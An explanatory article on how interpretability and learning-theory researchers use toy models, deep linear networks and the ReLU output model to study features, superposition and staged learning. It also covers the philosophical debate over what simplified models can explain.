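# Why superposition and feature learning are studied through linear and toy models

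## What are features, superposition and toy models?

In a neural network, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French or an image containing a curve. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Both are hard to study in a large network because nobody has a list of its true features to check results against. Much of what researchers know about them therefore comes from simplified models. Some of these are toy models, which are small networks usually trained on artificial data whose features the experimenter chose.

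### How a network computes and learns

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the layer's inputs by its own weights, sums the results and adds a constant called a bias. It then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The most important one here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, many layers could compute only what a single layer could, because a product of matrices is another matrix.

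The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. A layer of m neurons produces m activations for each input, and one can treat them as the coordinates of an arrow in m-dimensional space. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and their activations form the network's hidden representation of the input.

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, for instance by averaging the squared errors. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss and η for the step size. Training repeats this step many times. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026)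 points out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. The process is still hard to understand because so many weights change at once, and each affects how the others should change.

### Features as directions

The standard example comes from word embeddings, which assign each word a vector (often of a few hundred numbers) learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic on these vectors could track meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" thus behaves like a direction for gender, and adding it to other male words should give their female counterparts. This often works, but less reliably than the example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026),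 in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper that set off most of the later work on the subject, generalise the example. They call a representation linear if the activation vector h is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

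h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input and wᵢ is its direction. Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input. For example, whether a text is in French is a very nonlinear function of its letters.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. The hypothesis is appealing partly because a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step. A more complicated encoding would take several layers to decode.

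The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that all features are directions, and the weak version says that some are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. They think the strong version does have counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept the circle but define "linear" more broadly in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional, because a circle lies in a plane and a plane is a linear subspace. The toy models that follow use the narrow definition, with one direction per feature.

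The choice of feature also matters. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. The experimenters fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums trained to predict some property from a network's activations. They first tried probes that told white stones from black ones, which reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes that told "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose stones they were rather than their color.

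Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding network had discovered and chemists had not. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) want to prove theorems rather than develop a theory of meaning, so they define a feature broadly as any function from texts to numbers, whether or not a model represents it. Toy models avoid the problem of defining a feature because the experimenter generates the feature values and feeds them in.

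### More directions than dimensions

Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, which makes their dot product zero. If all the feature directions are orthogonal and of length one, the dot product of h with wᵢ recovers xᵢ exactly, because the other features contribute nothing to it. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions, because each must be linearly independent of the others.

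A space can hold many more directions if the angles between them need only be close to right angles. When the number of dimensions, m, is large, two random directions are usually nearly orthogonal; the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√m in size, or 0.06 when m is 300. The chance that its size exceeds a fixed tolerance shrinks exponentially as m grows, so one can draw exponentially many directions before any pair is likely to exceed that tolerance.

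When there are more feature directions than dimensions, some of them must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the classical lower limit on this overlap, the Welch bound. Among n directions in m dimensions, with n greater than m, at least one pair has a cosine with absolute value √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) or more. For 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions, this is about 0.05.

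A network that uses this extra room has its features in superposition. The overlap shows up when one reads a feature back. With directions of length one, the dot product of h with wᵢ is

xᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of xⱼ times wᵢ·wⱼ)

and everything after the first term is interference. Garg and colleagues call it positive when another feature inflates the reading and negative when it deflates it.

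For example, Elhage and colleagues saw a small network learn to represent five features in two dimensions. Each feature can be drawn as an arrow of length one, with the arrows 72° apart so that their tips form a regular pentagon. If the first feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero, the readings are 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two arrows on the far side. The last four readings should be zero. A ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, and a negative bias can offset the 0.31.

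No such repair is possible if all five features are active at the same strength, because the arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, as it would be if no feature were present. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is zero on most inputs. The activation probability p is the chance that a feature is nonzero on a given input. If p is 0.05 and the features are independent, any particular pair is active together on one input in 400, and collisions are rare enough for a network to tolerate.

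Shi and colleagues build this into their definition, which requires both overlapping directions and a single decoder, a map from activations back to feature values, that recovers every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. The decoder requirement matters because five directions can always be drawn in a plane, but they store very little information if nothing can recover the feature values.

The idea is older than the toy models. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied how word embeddings represent words with several senses, such as "tie", which can mean a garment or a drawn match. They argued that such a word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, with weights that depend on how often each sense occurs. To test this, they picked pairs of unrelated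 words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the invented word. With ten pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

They then tried to separate each word's senses. A single vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so they looked for one shared set of directions from which every word's vector could be built using at most five. About 2,000 directions worked best, in a space of 300 dimensions. For "tie", the method found directions for clothing, a sports season, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last of these was a mistake, as the final one or two directions for a word often were.

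This is recognisably superposition, though it differs slightly from superposition in a network's activations. The vector for "tie" is the same in every sentence, so it combines all the word's senses, while a network's activations on a given input combine only the features active on that input. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics older than either line of work, also studies how to recover a sparse vector from few measurements.

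### Polysemantic neurons

In trained networks, some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed that this happens because of superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition does imply polysemanticity, because each feature must affect at least one neuron, so with more features than neurons, some neuron must be affected by at least two.

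The reverse inference fails, and two neurons are enough to show it. Let the first neuron carry feature 1 and the second carry feature 2, so that h = (x₁, x₂). Now rotate both feature directions by 45°. The activations become

h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, so adding the activations and dividing by √2 returns x₁ exactly. The features don't interfere with each other, and they don't outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to argue that superposition should be defined by the angles between feature directions, which a rotation doesn't change, rather than by how individual neurons respond.

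In some layers of a trained network, nothing favors features that line up with individual neurons over rotated ones. The axes of a word embedding, for example, have no special meaning, because rotating all the vectors and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis. A layer that applies a ReLU to each coordinate separately does have one, which makes its features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

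Even with that incentive, several features can end up sharing a neuron. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. In these networks, random starting weights can still put several features on one neuron, and a training penalty that favours sparse activations can keep them there. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore poor evidence of superposition. Better evidence requires the feature directions, which in a toy model are columns of a weight matrix. In a large network, researchers have to estimate them, for example with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sparse combinations of many learned directions.

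### Two meanings of "feature"

So far, "feature" has meant a meaningful property that a trained network's activations encode. This is the word's sense in interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Learning theorists use a weaker sense when they ask whether a network "learns features". By the minimum standard that Simon and colleagues report, feature learning requires the hidden activations for a given input to move away from their starting values during training. Training that changes the output but barely changes the hidden representation is called lazy, and training that does change the representation is called rich.

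Neither notion implies the other. Suppose training only rotates a hidden layer's activations, and the next layer undoes the rotation. The activations change for almost every input, which meets the theorists' minimum for feature learning, but the layer encodes exactly what it did before. Conversely, a layer whose weights stay frozen at their random starting values learns no features in the theorists' sense, but its activations still depend on the input, and a probe may well read some meaningful property from them.

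No agreed formal definition connects the two meanings of "feature". Simon and colleagues include among the field's open questions how to define the features of interpretability from first principles and how they relate to the more precise distinction between lazy and rich training. Until someone answers these questions, applying a result about one kind of feature to the other requires an extra argument.

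### Three kinds of simplified model

Different simplified models suit different questions. A deep linear network keeps the layers but drops the activation functions. Doubling its input doubles its output, but doubling all the weights of a two-layer version quadruples the output, so training is still nonlinear. A linearised network instead replaces the original network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights θ₀. This approximation is a straight-line function of the weights but can still be highly nonlinear in the input.

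The ReLU output model, a toy model from Elhage and colleagues, is linear in neither its inputs nor its parameters. It compresses n feature values into m hidden dimensions with a matrix W, maps them back with the transpose of W, then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. It is trained on synthetic data in which each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, weighted by the importance the experimenter assigns to each feature.

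| Model | Output for input x | Linear in | What researchers use it to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, with at least two layers | The input, not the weights | The order in which training picks up parts of a task |
| Linearised network | f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀), with the gradient taken over the weights | The weights, not the input | Training in which the hidden representation barely moves |
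| ReLU output model | ReLU(WᵀWx + b) | Neither | How n features fit into fewer than n dimensions |

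## Why study simplified models at all?

All three models in the table leave out most of a real network. The ReLU output model, for example, has one weight matrix and learns from random numbers, while a large language model has billions of weights and learns from text whose structure nobody can fully describe. The case for studying such small models starts from a view about why large networks are hard to understand.

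### The obstacle is complexity

In many sciences, researchers have to infer the basic equations from indirect observations, but the equations of a neural network are already known. Simon and colleagues point out that its designers wrote down the architecture, the loss and the rule for updating the weights, and that they can inspect every training example. Training is still hard to understand because the weights affect one another and settings such as the step size have subtle effects. Someone who saved every weight of a language model at every step of training might still not know why it learned one skill before another.

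Physicists have long dealt with this kind of difficulty by solving simpler systems first, such as a weight on a spring, the hydrogen atom with its single electron, and the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that each point up or down. They also study limits. The ideal gas law comes from a calculation with infinitely many particles, yet it describes finite amounts of real gas well. Simon and colleagues compare deep linear networks and linearised networks to the solved systems, and infinitely wide networks to the infinite gas.

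They call the research programme built on this analogy "learning mechanics". It aims to predict coarse quantities, such as a network's loss or how far its representations move during training, in the average case. It leaves the meaning of individual features to interpretability, which they compare to biology, while learning mechanics is the underlying physics. Solved models suggest what to look for in realistic networks and constrain future theories, because a complete theory of deep learning must also give the right answers for the simple cases.

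The analogy has a weak point, which Simon and colleagues partly acknowledge. They expect a theory suited to realistic networks to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and toy models are both small and handcrafted. If some regularities of large networks arise only because of their size, a model with two hidden dimensions will not show them, even if we solve it completely.

### Four jobs for a simplified model

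How much realism a simplified model needs depends on what a researcher wants from it.

A simplified model can prove that something is possible. For example, a network trained by ordinary gradient descent arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, so training can produce superposition without anyone designing it in. One example is enough to prove this, so it hardly matters that the example is artificial.

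A simplified model can also isolate a cause by removing other possible causes. Deep linear networks have no activation functions, yet their loss can still fall in sudden drops separated by plateaus, so activation functions are not necessary for that pattern. However, a large network could show the same pattern for some other reason.

Simplified models also give researchers true features to check a network's learned features against. Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Chizat and others, in which a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" with three. The experimenters had built the teacher, so they knew which three directions the student should learn. When they scaled the student's output down, its weights grew and clustered around those directions, but when they scaled the output up, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. With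 an ordinary dataset, they would have had no known directions to compare the weights with, and the falling loss would have looked like success in both cases.

Finally, a solvable model can give exact predictions to test on a larger system. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe one such test, from earlier work by Nam and others, in *Position*, a paper that urges theorists to solve layered linear models first. The task was a mixture of parity problems, some much more frequent than others. Solving each one meant determining whether a few chosen bits of the input contained an odd or even number of ones. The solvable model had two layers and no activation functions, and it received the answer to each parity problem as an input, so it only had to learn how strongly to use each answer. After the researchers calibrated the model on a single problem, its equations closely matched how an ordinary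 two-layer ReLU network learned the other problems across different training times, amounts of data and numbers of parameters.

### Linear first or smallest first?

Nam and colleagues recommend the second of these uses, isolating a cause, to the whole field. They want new studies to treat the interaction between layers as a network's key feature, ahead of its activation functions, until researchers have found the limits of that approach.

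When a network multiplies the weights of two layers together, the size of each layer's weights sets how fast the other's change. If both start small, learning is slow at first and then speeds up abruptly. A single-layer linear model has no such feedback and starts learning every part of a task at once.

They use this feedback to explain four phenomena in ordinary networks. The first is emergence, the sudden appearance of a skill as a model gets more data or parameters. The second is neural collapse, in which the activations in an image classifier's last hidden layer form one tight cluster for each class. The other two are whether training is lazy or rich, and grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Researchers had often looked to the data or the activation functions to explain such effects. If a layered linear model shows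 the same effect, anyone who explains it by activation functions has to justify including them.

The parity experiment shows both a strength and a limitation of this policy. The linear model got the timing right, but it took the parities as inputs, and no linear network could have computed them from the raw bits. The ReLU network had to build those features itself. Nam and colleagues argue that the problems differ so much in frequency that the ReLU network learns them at different times, which makes it reasonable to treat the features as separate and ready-made. This is a fair defence of the timing predictions, but it does little to explain how a network constructs a feature.

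Elhage and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting from superposition and looking for a very small model that still showed it. The model had to keep a ReLU at the output, because without one it does not put features in superposition. A researcher who refused to consider activation functions until linear models were no longer useful could have spent years without encountering superposition.

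The two policies conflict less in practice than in principle. Elhage and colleagues also trained the purely linear version for comparison, and it did not show superposition, which suggests that the ReLU is needed. A linear model is therefore a good control even when it explains the phenomenon poorly. Looking for the smallest model that works carries the opposite risk, since a small model may reproduce a phenomenon for a different reason than a large network does.

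### How something could happen and how it does

Philosophers of science have asked when a model known to be false can explain anything. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) describes toy models as extremely simple, strongly idealised models of a real phenomenon. Some idealisations omit parts of the real system, as a deep linear network omits activation functions. Others distort it, as when a theorist assumes that a layer has infinitely many neurons. The ReLU output model does both, because it reduces a network to one narrow layer and treats features as statistically independent, which the features of real text surely are not.

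According to Reutlinger and colleagues, what a simplified model can explain depends partly on whether a well-confirmed theory supports it. For example, a model of the solar system that contains only the Sun and one planet gives the planet an elliptical orbit, which is slightly wrong because the other planets also pull on it. Physicists can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and calculate the correction, so they can treat the simple model as approximately true. The model therefore gives what Reutlinger and colleagues call how-actually understanding, which means it identifies what really produces the orbit.

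Their contrasting example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of agents start at random positions on a grid, and an agent moves only when fewer than about 30% of its neighbors belong to its own group. Segregated neighborhoods soon form, even if the agents prefer mixed ones. The model gives how-possibly understanding, because it shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes. It cannot show that Chicago became segregated in this way, because it leaves out income, education and much else, and there is no established theory of cities for adding them back.

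Reutlinger and colleagues do not discuss neural networks, which fit neither case neatly. Researchers know the exact rule for updating a network's weights, and a deep linear network follows that rule, so in one respect it resembles the model of the Sun and one planet. But Newton's laws let an astronomer calculate what the missing planets would do, whereas knowing the update rule does not usually let researchers calculate what will happen when the activation functions are put back. They have to train the network to find out. For data, they lack even an established theory of what natural text or images contain. The synthetic features of the ReLU output model are invented, much like Schelling's grid. On its own, the model shows how superposition could make neurons in a language model polysemantic, but only evidence from language models can show that it does.

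How-possibly understanding is still useful because it can settle whether something is possible and lead to better models. Reutlinger and colleagues give the example of an income model in which pairs of agents pool all their money and divide it at random. A later version let the agents keep some savings, and it matched real income data more closely. But adding realism can also make a model harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents based on demographic records, and they doubt that anyone could grasp how it works. Researchers who kept adding realistic parts to a toy network would eventually rebuild the large network that they could not understand.

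*It's not a game*, another philosophical paper on toy models, argues that a toy model may also be accurate when read less literally. Read literally, the ReLU output model describes features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a poor description of language. A looser reading could be that networks overlap their features more when those features are sparser. This claim is less precise, but it applies to many more networks and is more likely to be true of them.

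Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, offer a different account of why simple models explain. They argue that the explanation comes from separately showing why the details that differ across a whole class of systems do not affect their large-scale behavior, not from features that the model shares with the real system. Physicists can show this for some systems, such as fluids and magnets, which behave alike near certain critical points. They use a method called the renormalisation group, which tracks what still matters as one views a system from further away.

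Other philosophers dispute this. Lange (2015) objects in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that the proposal may turn back into an appeal to shared features. Povich (2018) argues in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* that the renormalisation group cannot supply the required account by itself. Whoever is right, anyone who applies a toy result to a language model needs some reason to think that the omitted details don't matter.

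Simon and colleagues collect some evidence that networks with different architectures, starting weights and training data often learn similar representations, and that the similarity tends to grow as the networks get larger and better. But how similar the representations look depends heavily on the measure researchers choose. The comparisons also mostly involve networks trained on realistic tasks, so they give more support for applying a result from one such network to another than for applying a result from a toy model to a realistic network.

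### Objections from the field's record

Researchers have worked on the theory of neural networks for decades, but engineers still train them largely by trial and error. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), a post by LawrenceC on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes one reason for pessimism about such theory. Until about 2016, many theorists measured how complicated a function each type of network could represent, and tried to use this to explain why networks do well on new data. Zhang and colleagues then trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels. On one common dataset, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true ones. The same network and training method could thus either learn something general or memorise noise. The theorists' mathematics was sound, but they had simplified away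 the data, and no measure that ignored the data could distinguish these outcomes.

Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that many more people now work on its theory, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. They add that engineers already use some of the theory, including a rule for choosing a learning rate on a narrow network and reusing it on a much wider one.

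In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), a response to Simon and colleagues, LawrenceC complained that learning mechanics has mostly explained things people already knew. LawrenceC allowed that the learning-rate rule is an exception, but noted that one could also derive it by experiment or from a simple toy model. A few days later, LawrenceC partly retracted this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026). Through further reading, LawrenceC had learned that the rule grew out of years of work by several groups on very wide networks, a tradition that had made cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. But LawrenceC still thought that a theory of which features networks learn was far from established.

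Yet the same critic, LawrenceC, wrote in a reply to a comment on *Quick Paper Review* that the toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. This is good evidence that the toy models have been a fruitful source of ideas, but weaker evidence that they describe large networks correctly, since a tool can be useful even if the model that inspired it is wrong in important ways. The toy models also don't deserve all the credit, because Arora and colleagues were already splitting word vectors into sparse combinations of directions in 2016.

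A related objection is that solvable models are too far from language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time. In the meantime, they hope for local theories that each explain one part of training, as the learning-rate rule does. *Quick Paper Review* counters that learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so could not be used to audit that network.

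Commenters on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* examined the physics analogy more closely. One imagined people before the Second World War who wanted to know whether the Sun would destroy the Earth. Physicists had solved the hydrogen atom and had some useful limits and a few rough rules. None of these alone explained the Sun, but abandoning them for that reason would have been a mistake.

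LawrenceC answered that physicists of the 1930s were much better off than deep learning theorists are now. They knew from the spectrum of sunlight that the Sun contained hydrogen and helium. They also knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, which pointed to the source of the Sun's energy. Deep learning theorists know of statistical regularities, such as the smooth fall in loss as models grow, but they have only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems.

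LawrenceC suggested Lord Kelvin as a closer parallel. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated that the Sun was about 20 million years old, but biological evidence required at least hundreds of millions of years. More work with the same physics would not have helped, because it did not include nuclear energy. An exact solution to a toy model is similarly useless if the simplification has removed the cause of the phenomenon being studied.

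Other critics think the field lacks a theory of data. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argued that learning theory is now sophisticated enough that its failure to explain the best language models suggests much of the complexity lies in the data. LawrenceC replied that the learner must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want theories of both learning and data, and they list a theory of natural data among the field's open problems.

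In superposition, the effects of the data and the network are hard to separate. The activation probability p, which governs how often features interfere with each other, is a property of the data, while the nonlinearity that reduces this interference is part of the network. An experimenter can change p in a toy model and observe the result, but no amount of analysis of that model can reveal what p is for the features of English text, or which of those features tend to occur together.

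### When to believe a toy result

A toy result should hold up under changes to the toy model's assumptions before anyone applies it to a large network. With the ReLU output model, a researcher can make the features correlated, change how their values are distributed, or use a different loss. If the result disappears under one of these changes, the researcher then needs to check whether large networks satisfy the original assumption. Some results may be more robust than others. For example, superposition could easily persist under a change that eliminates the pentagon arrangement of features. Varying the model's size is especially useful, because the other changes all leave the model small. An effect that fades as n and m grow is unlikely to appear in a language model.

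A toy result should also make a quantitative prediction, preferably one that researchers fix before seeing the data. Polysemantic neurons are a weak test of the theory of superposition because researchers had already seen them and built the theory to explain them. The parity experiment was a stronger test because researchers calibrated on one problem and predicted the rest. The learning-rate rule passed a stronger test still, since it works on networks that engineers want to train. Even then, a correct prediction may not confirm the whole argument behind it. Simon and colleagues note that the theory behind the rule concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain how well the rule works at practical widths.

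The result also has to explain the evidence better than rival explanations that predict the same thing. Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but so does the explanation that they arise from random starting weights. Researchers can distinguish the two by studying wide layers, where a shortage of neurons cannot explain any polysemantic neurons that remain. Lecomte and colleagues found some of these in the networks they studied.

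Explanations of emergence need a similar comparison. Nam and colleagues attribute the sudden appearance of a skill to feedback between layers, which makes its timing depend on how often the skill comes up in training. Other researchers think that a complex ability appears suddenly once the simpler skills it requires have accumulated. An experimenter could make the complex task rarer in training while leaving practice of the simpler skills unchanged. If the complex ability then appeared much later, the result would favor the feedback explanation, while little or no delay would favor the other.

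## What do deep linear networks show about how features are learned?

The second layer of a linear network W₂W₁x adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns. Gradient descent adjusts W₁ and W₂ separately, and the effect of changing one depends on the current value of the other, so the equations for how the weights change during training are nonlinear. Under certain conditions, researchers can solve these equations exactly and work out when the network will learn each part of its task.

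### Two weights in a row

The smallest example has one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The network computes abx, where a and b are its weights, and the correct output is sx. If v is the average of x², half the average squared error is ½v(s − ab)². Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = vb(s − ab) and db/dt = va(s − ab)

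Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, multiplied by the remaining error. This is the feedback between layers that Nam and colleagues emphasise. The two rates also keep a² − b² constant, so weights that start equal stay equal. Writing u for the product ab, and setting a = b, gives

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = v(a² + b²)(s − u) = 2vu(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows until it runs short of food. The product grows slowly while it is small, fastest when it reaches s/2, and slowly again as it approaches s. If it starts at u₀, then

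u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2vst))

A one-layer model has a single weight θ and no feedback. This weight changes at the rate v(s − θ), so if it starts at zero, it follows θ(t) = s(1 − e^(−vt)), which rises fastest at the beginning.

Now suppose three independent inputs have variances 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and each has a target of 1. In the layered model, each input has a pair of weights whose product starts at 0.001, while in the one-layer model each input has one weight that starts at zero.

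| Input variance | Layered model reaches half its target at | One-layer model reaches half its target at | Layered model's progress when its first input is half learned | One-layer model's progress when its first input is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | t = 6.9 | t = 1.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | t = 17.3 | t = 3.5 | 1.6% | 24% |
| 0.1 | t = 34.5 | t = 6.9 | 0.4% | 13% |

The one-layer model learns all three inputs at once, at different speeds. The two-layer model has barely started on the second input when it is halfway through the first. The second layer adds a long delay before the rise toward each input's target, and the delay is longest for the inputs with the smallest variance. The rise itself is no steeper than in the one-layer model. For the first input, going from 10% to 90% of the target takes about 4.4 units of time in both models.

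A smaller starting product delays the rise in the product but doesn't change how long the rise takes, so the stages become more distinct. With a starting product of 0.001, the second input is about 9% learned by the time the first is 99% learned. With a starting product of one millionth, it is only about 0.2% learned. If both weights start at exactly zero, neither ever changes. That point is a saddle, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Networks with small starting weights begin near such a saddle and take time to leave it.

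### From two weights to whole matrices

In the logistic solution, the growth rate 2vs is twice the average product of the input and the correct output. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, extended this result to networks with many inputs and outputs. They collected the average product of each output with each input in the input-output correlation matrix. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs one direction in the input space with one direction in the output space, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two are correlated.

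Under the right conditions, each mode behaves like a separate pair of weights. Its strength u in the network follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

in suitable units of time. A mode takes about (1/s)ln(s/ε) to go from a small starting strength ε to within ε of its final value, so the network learns strong modes before weak ones. As it learns a mode, its first layer begins to pass that mode's input direction into the hidden layer. This counts as feature learning in the theorists' sense, since the hidden activations change. The network also finds the direction from the data, without anyone specifying it. However, every feature it can find is a weighted sum of the inputs.

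Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 artificial items, each with 1,000 properties. They generated the properties with a five-level branching tree. Each property had a 10% chance of flipping at every branch, so items on nearby branches had similar properties. The strongest modes of such data separate the largest branches, so a network learns broad categories before fine ones. The formula closely matched a linear network that started from small random weights. It also matched a network with tanh activations, which squash each value to between −1 and 1, reasonably well. Saxe and colleagues warned that this second match probably depended on the problem.

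Psychologists had long used nonlinear networks to model how young children learn concepts, including how they distinguish broad categories before narrow ones. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, Saxe and others later showed that deep linear networks reproduce much of this development, at least qualitatively.

If the hidden layer has only m neurons, the network learns just the m strongest modes. Elhage and colleagues later used this result to explain why linear models do not show superposition.

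More layers make the wait longer. When all L weights along a mode start equal, its strength follows

du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L) (s − u)

With one layer (L = 1), learning follows an exponential curve, and with two (L = 2), it follows a logistic curve. When the starting weights are small, halving them all adds a fixed amount to the delay before rapid learning in a two-layer network but roughly doubles that delay in a three-layer one.

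A larger starting strength avoids most of this delay. Saxe and colleagues predicted that very deep linear networks could then learn in a number of steps that hardly depends on depth. They trained networks of up to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits and found this result when the starting weights were random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. With ordinary random matrices, scaled to preserve lengths only on average, learning took longer as networks got deeper.

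### What the exact solution assumes

The solution requires whitened inputs, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each layer's starting weights must also line up with the modes of the data, so that the modes do not compete for the same hidden directions. Small random weights meet this condition only approximately, and the resulting competition delays learning somewhat. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) saw linear networks learn in stages even from large starting weights, provided that those weights used only a few independent directions.

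A further assumption is that training follows gradient flow. Muon, an optimiser now used to train large models, is based on spectral descent, which takes equal-sized steps along all the singular directions of the gradient. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that a deep linear network trained by spectral descent learns all its modes at the same time, without passing through the saddles. A layered structure alone therefore does not guarantee sequential learning, even when the data are the same.

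This result applies when each step uses the whole dataset. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from small batches of examples, which adds noise. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this noise restores sequential learning. When the gradient is small compared with the noise, the average spectral step is roughly proportional to the gradient, so training again resembles gradient flow.

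*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) solves for the end state of training rather than its course. The solution covers networks of any depth and width, including networks with random noise.

### Predicting when a ReLU network acquires a skill

The successful predictions in the parity experiment came from the logistic curve. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons on five parity tasks. Each input contained 32 random bits, three of which mattered for any given task, and five control bits that indicated the task. The most common task made up about 59% of the examples and the rarest about 4.5%.

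Their solvable model had the form

f(x) = a₁b₁g₁(x) + a₂b₂g₂(x) + … + a₅b₅g₅(x)

where gₖ is a ready-made function that gives the correct parity on task k and zero on every other task. Only one of these functions is nonzero on any input, so each pair of weights learns independently and follows its own logistic curve. The frequency of a task plays the part that the input variance played in the two-weight example. The rarest task should therefore appear about 13 times later than the most common one.

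Nam and colleagues calibrated the model on a single task. They had to slow its learning by a factor of 22 because, unlike the network, it does not have to learn the parity functions. With the same factor, the model predicted when the five-task network would acquire each skill.

They made similar predictions for the amount of data and the size of the network. The ready-made model can learn a skill from one example and with only one pair of weights. They estimated from a single task that the ReLU network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons per skill, and these numbers also worked for the five tasks.

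The ReLU network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because it spread the skill over several neurons that grew at different speeds. Its skills also appeared more abruptly than predicted as the amount of data increased. Nam and colleagues suspect this happened because the network treated a handful of examples of a rare task as noise. When they varied the number of neurons, the results differed considerably between runs, and some networks used their few neurons for rarer tasks. They also trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on similar tasks. The times at which its skills appeared depended on task frequency as the model predicted.

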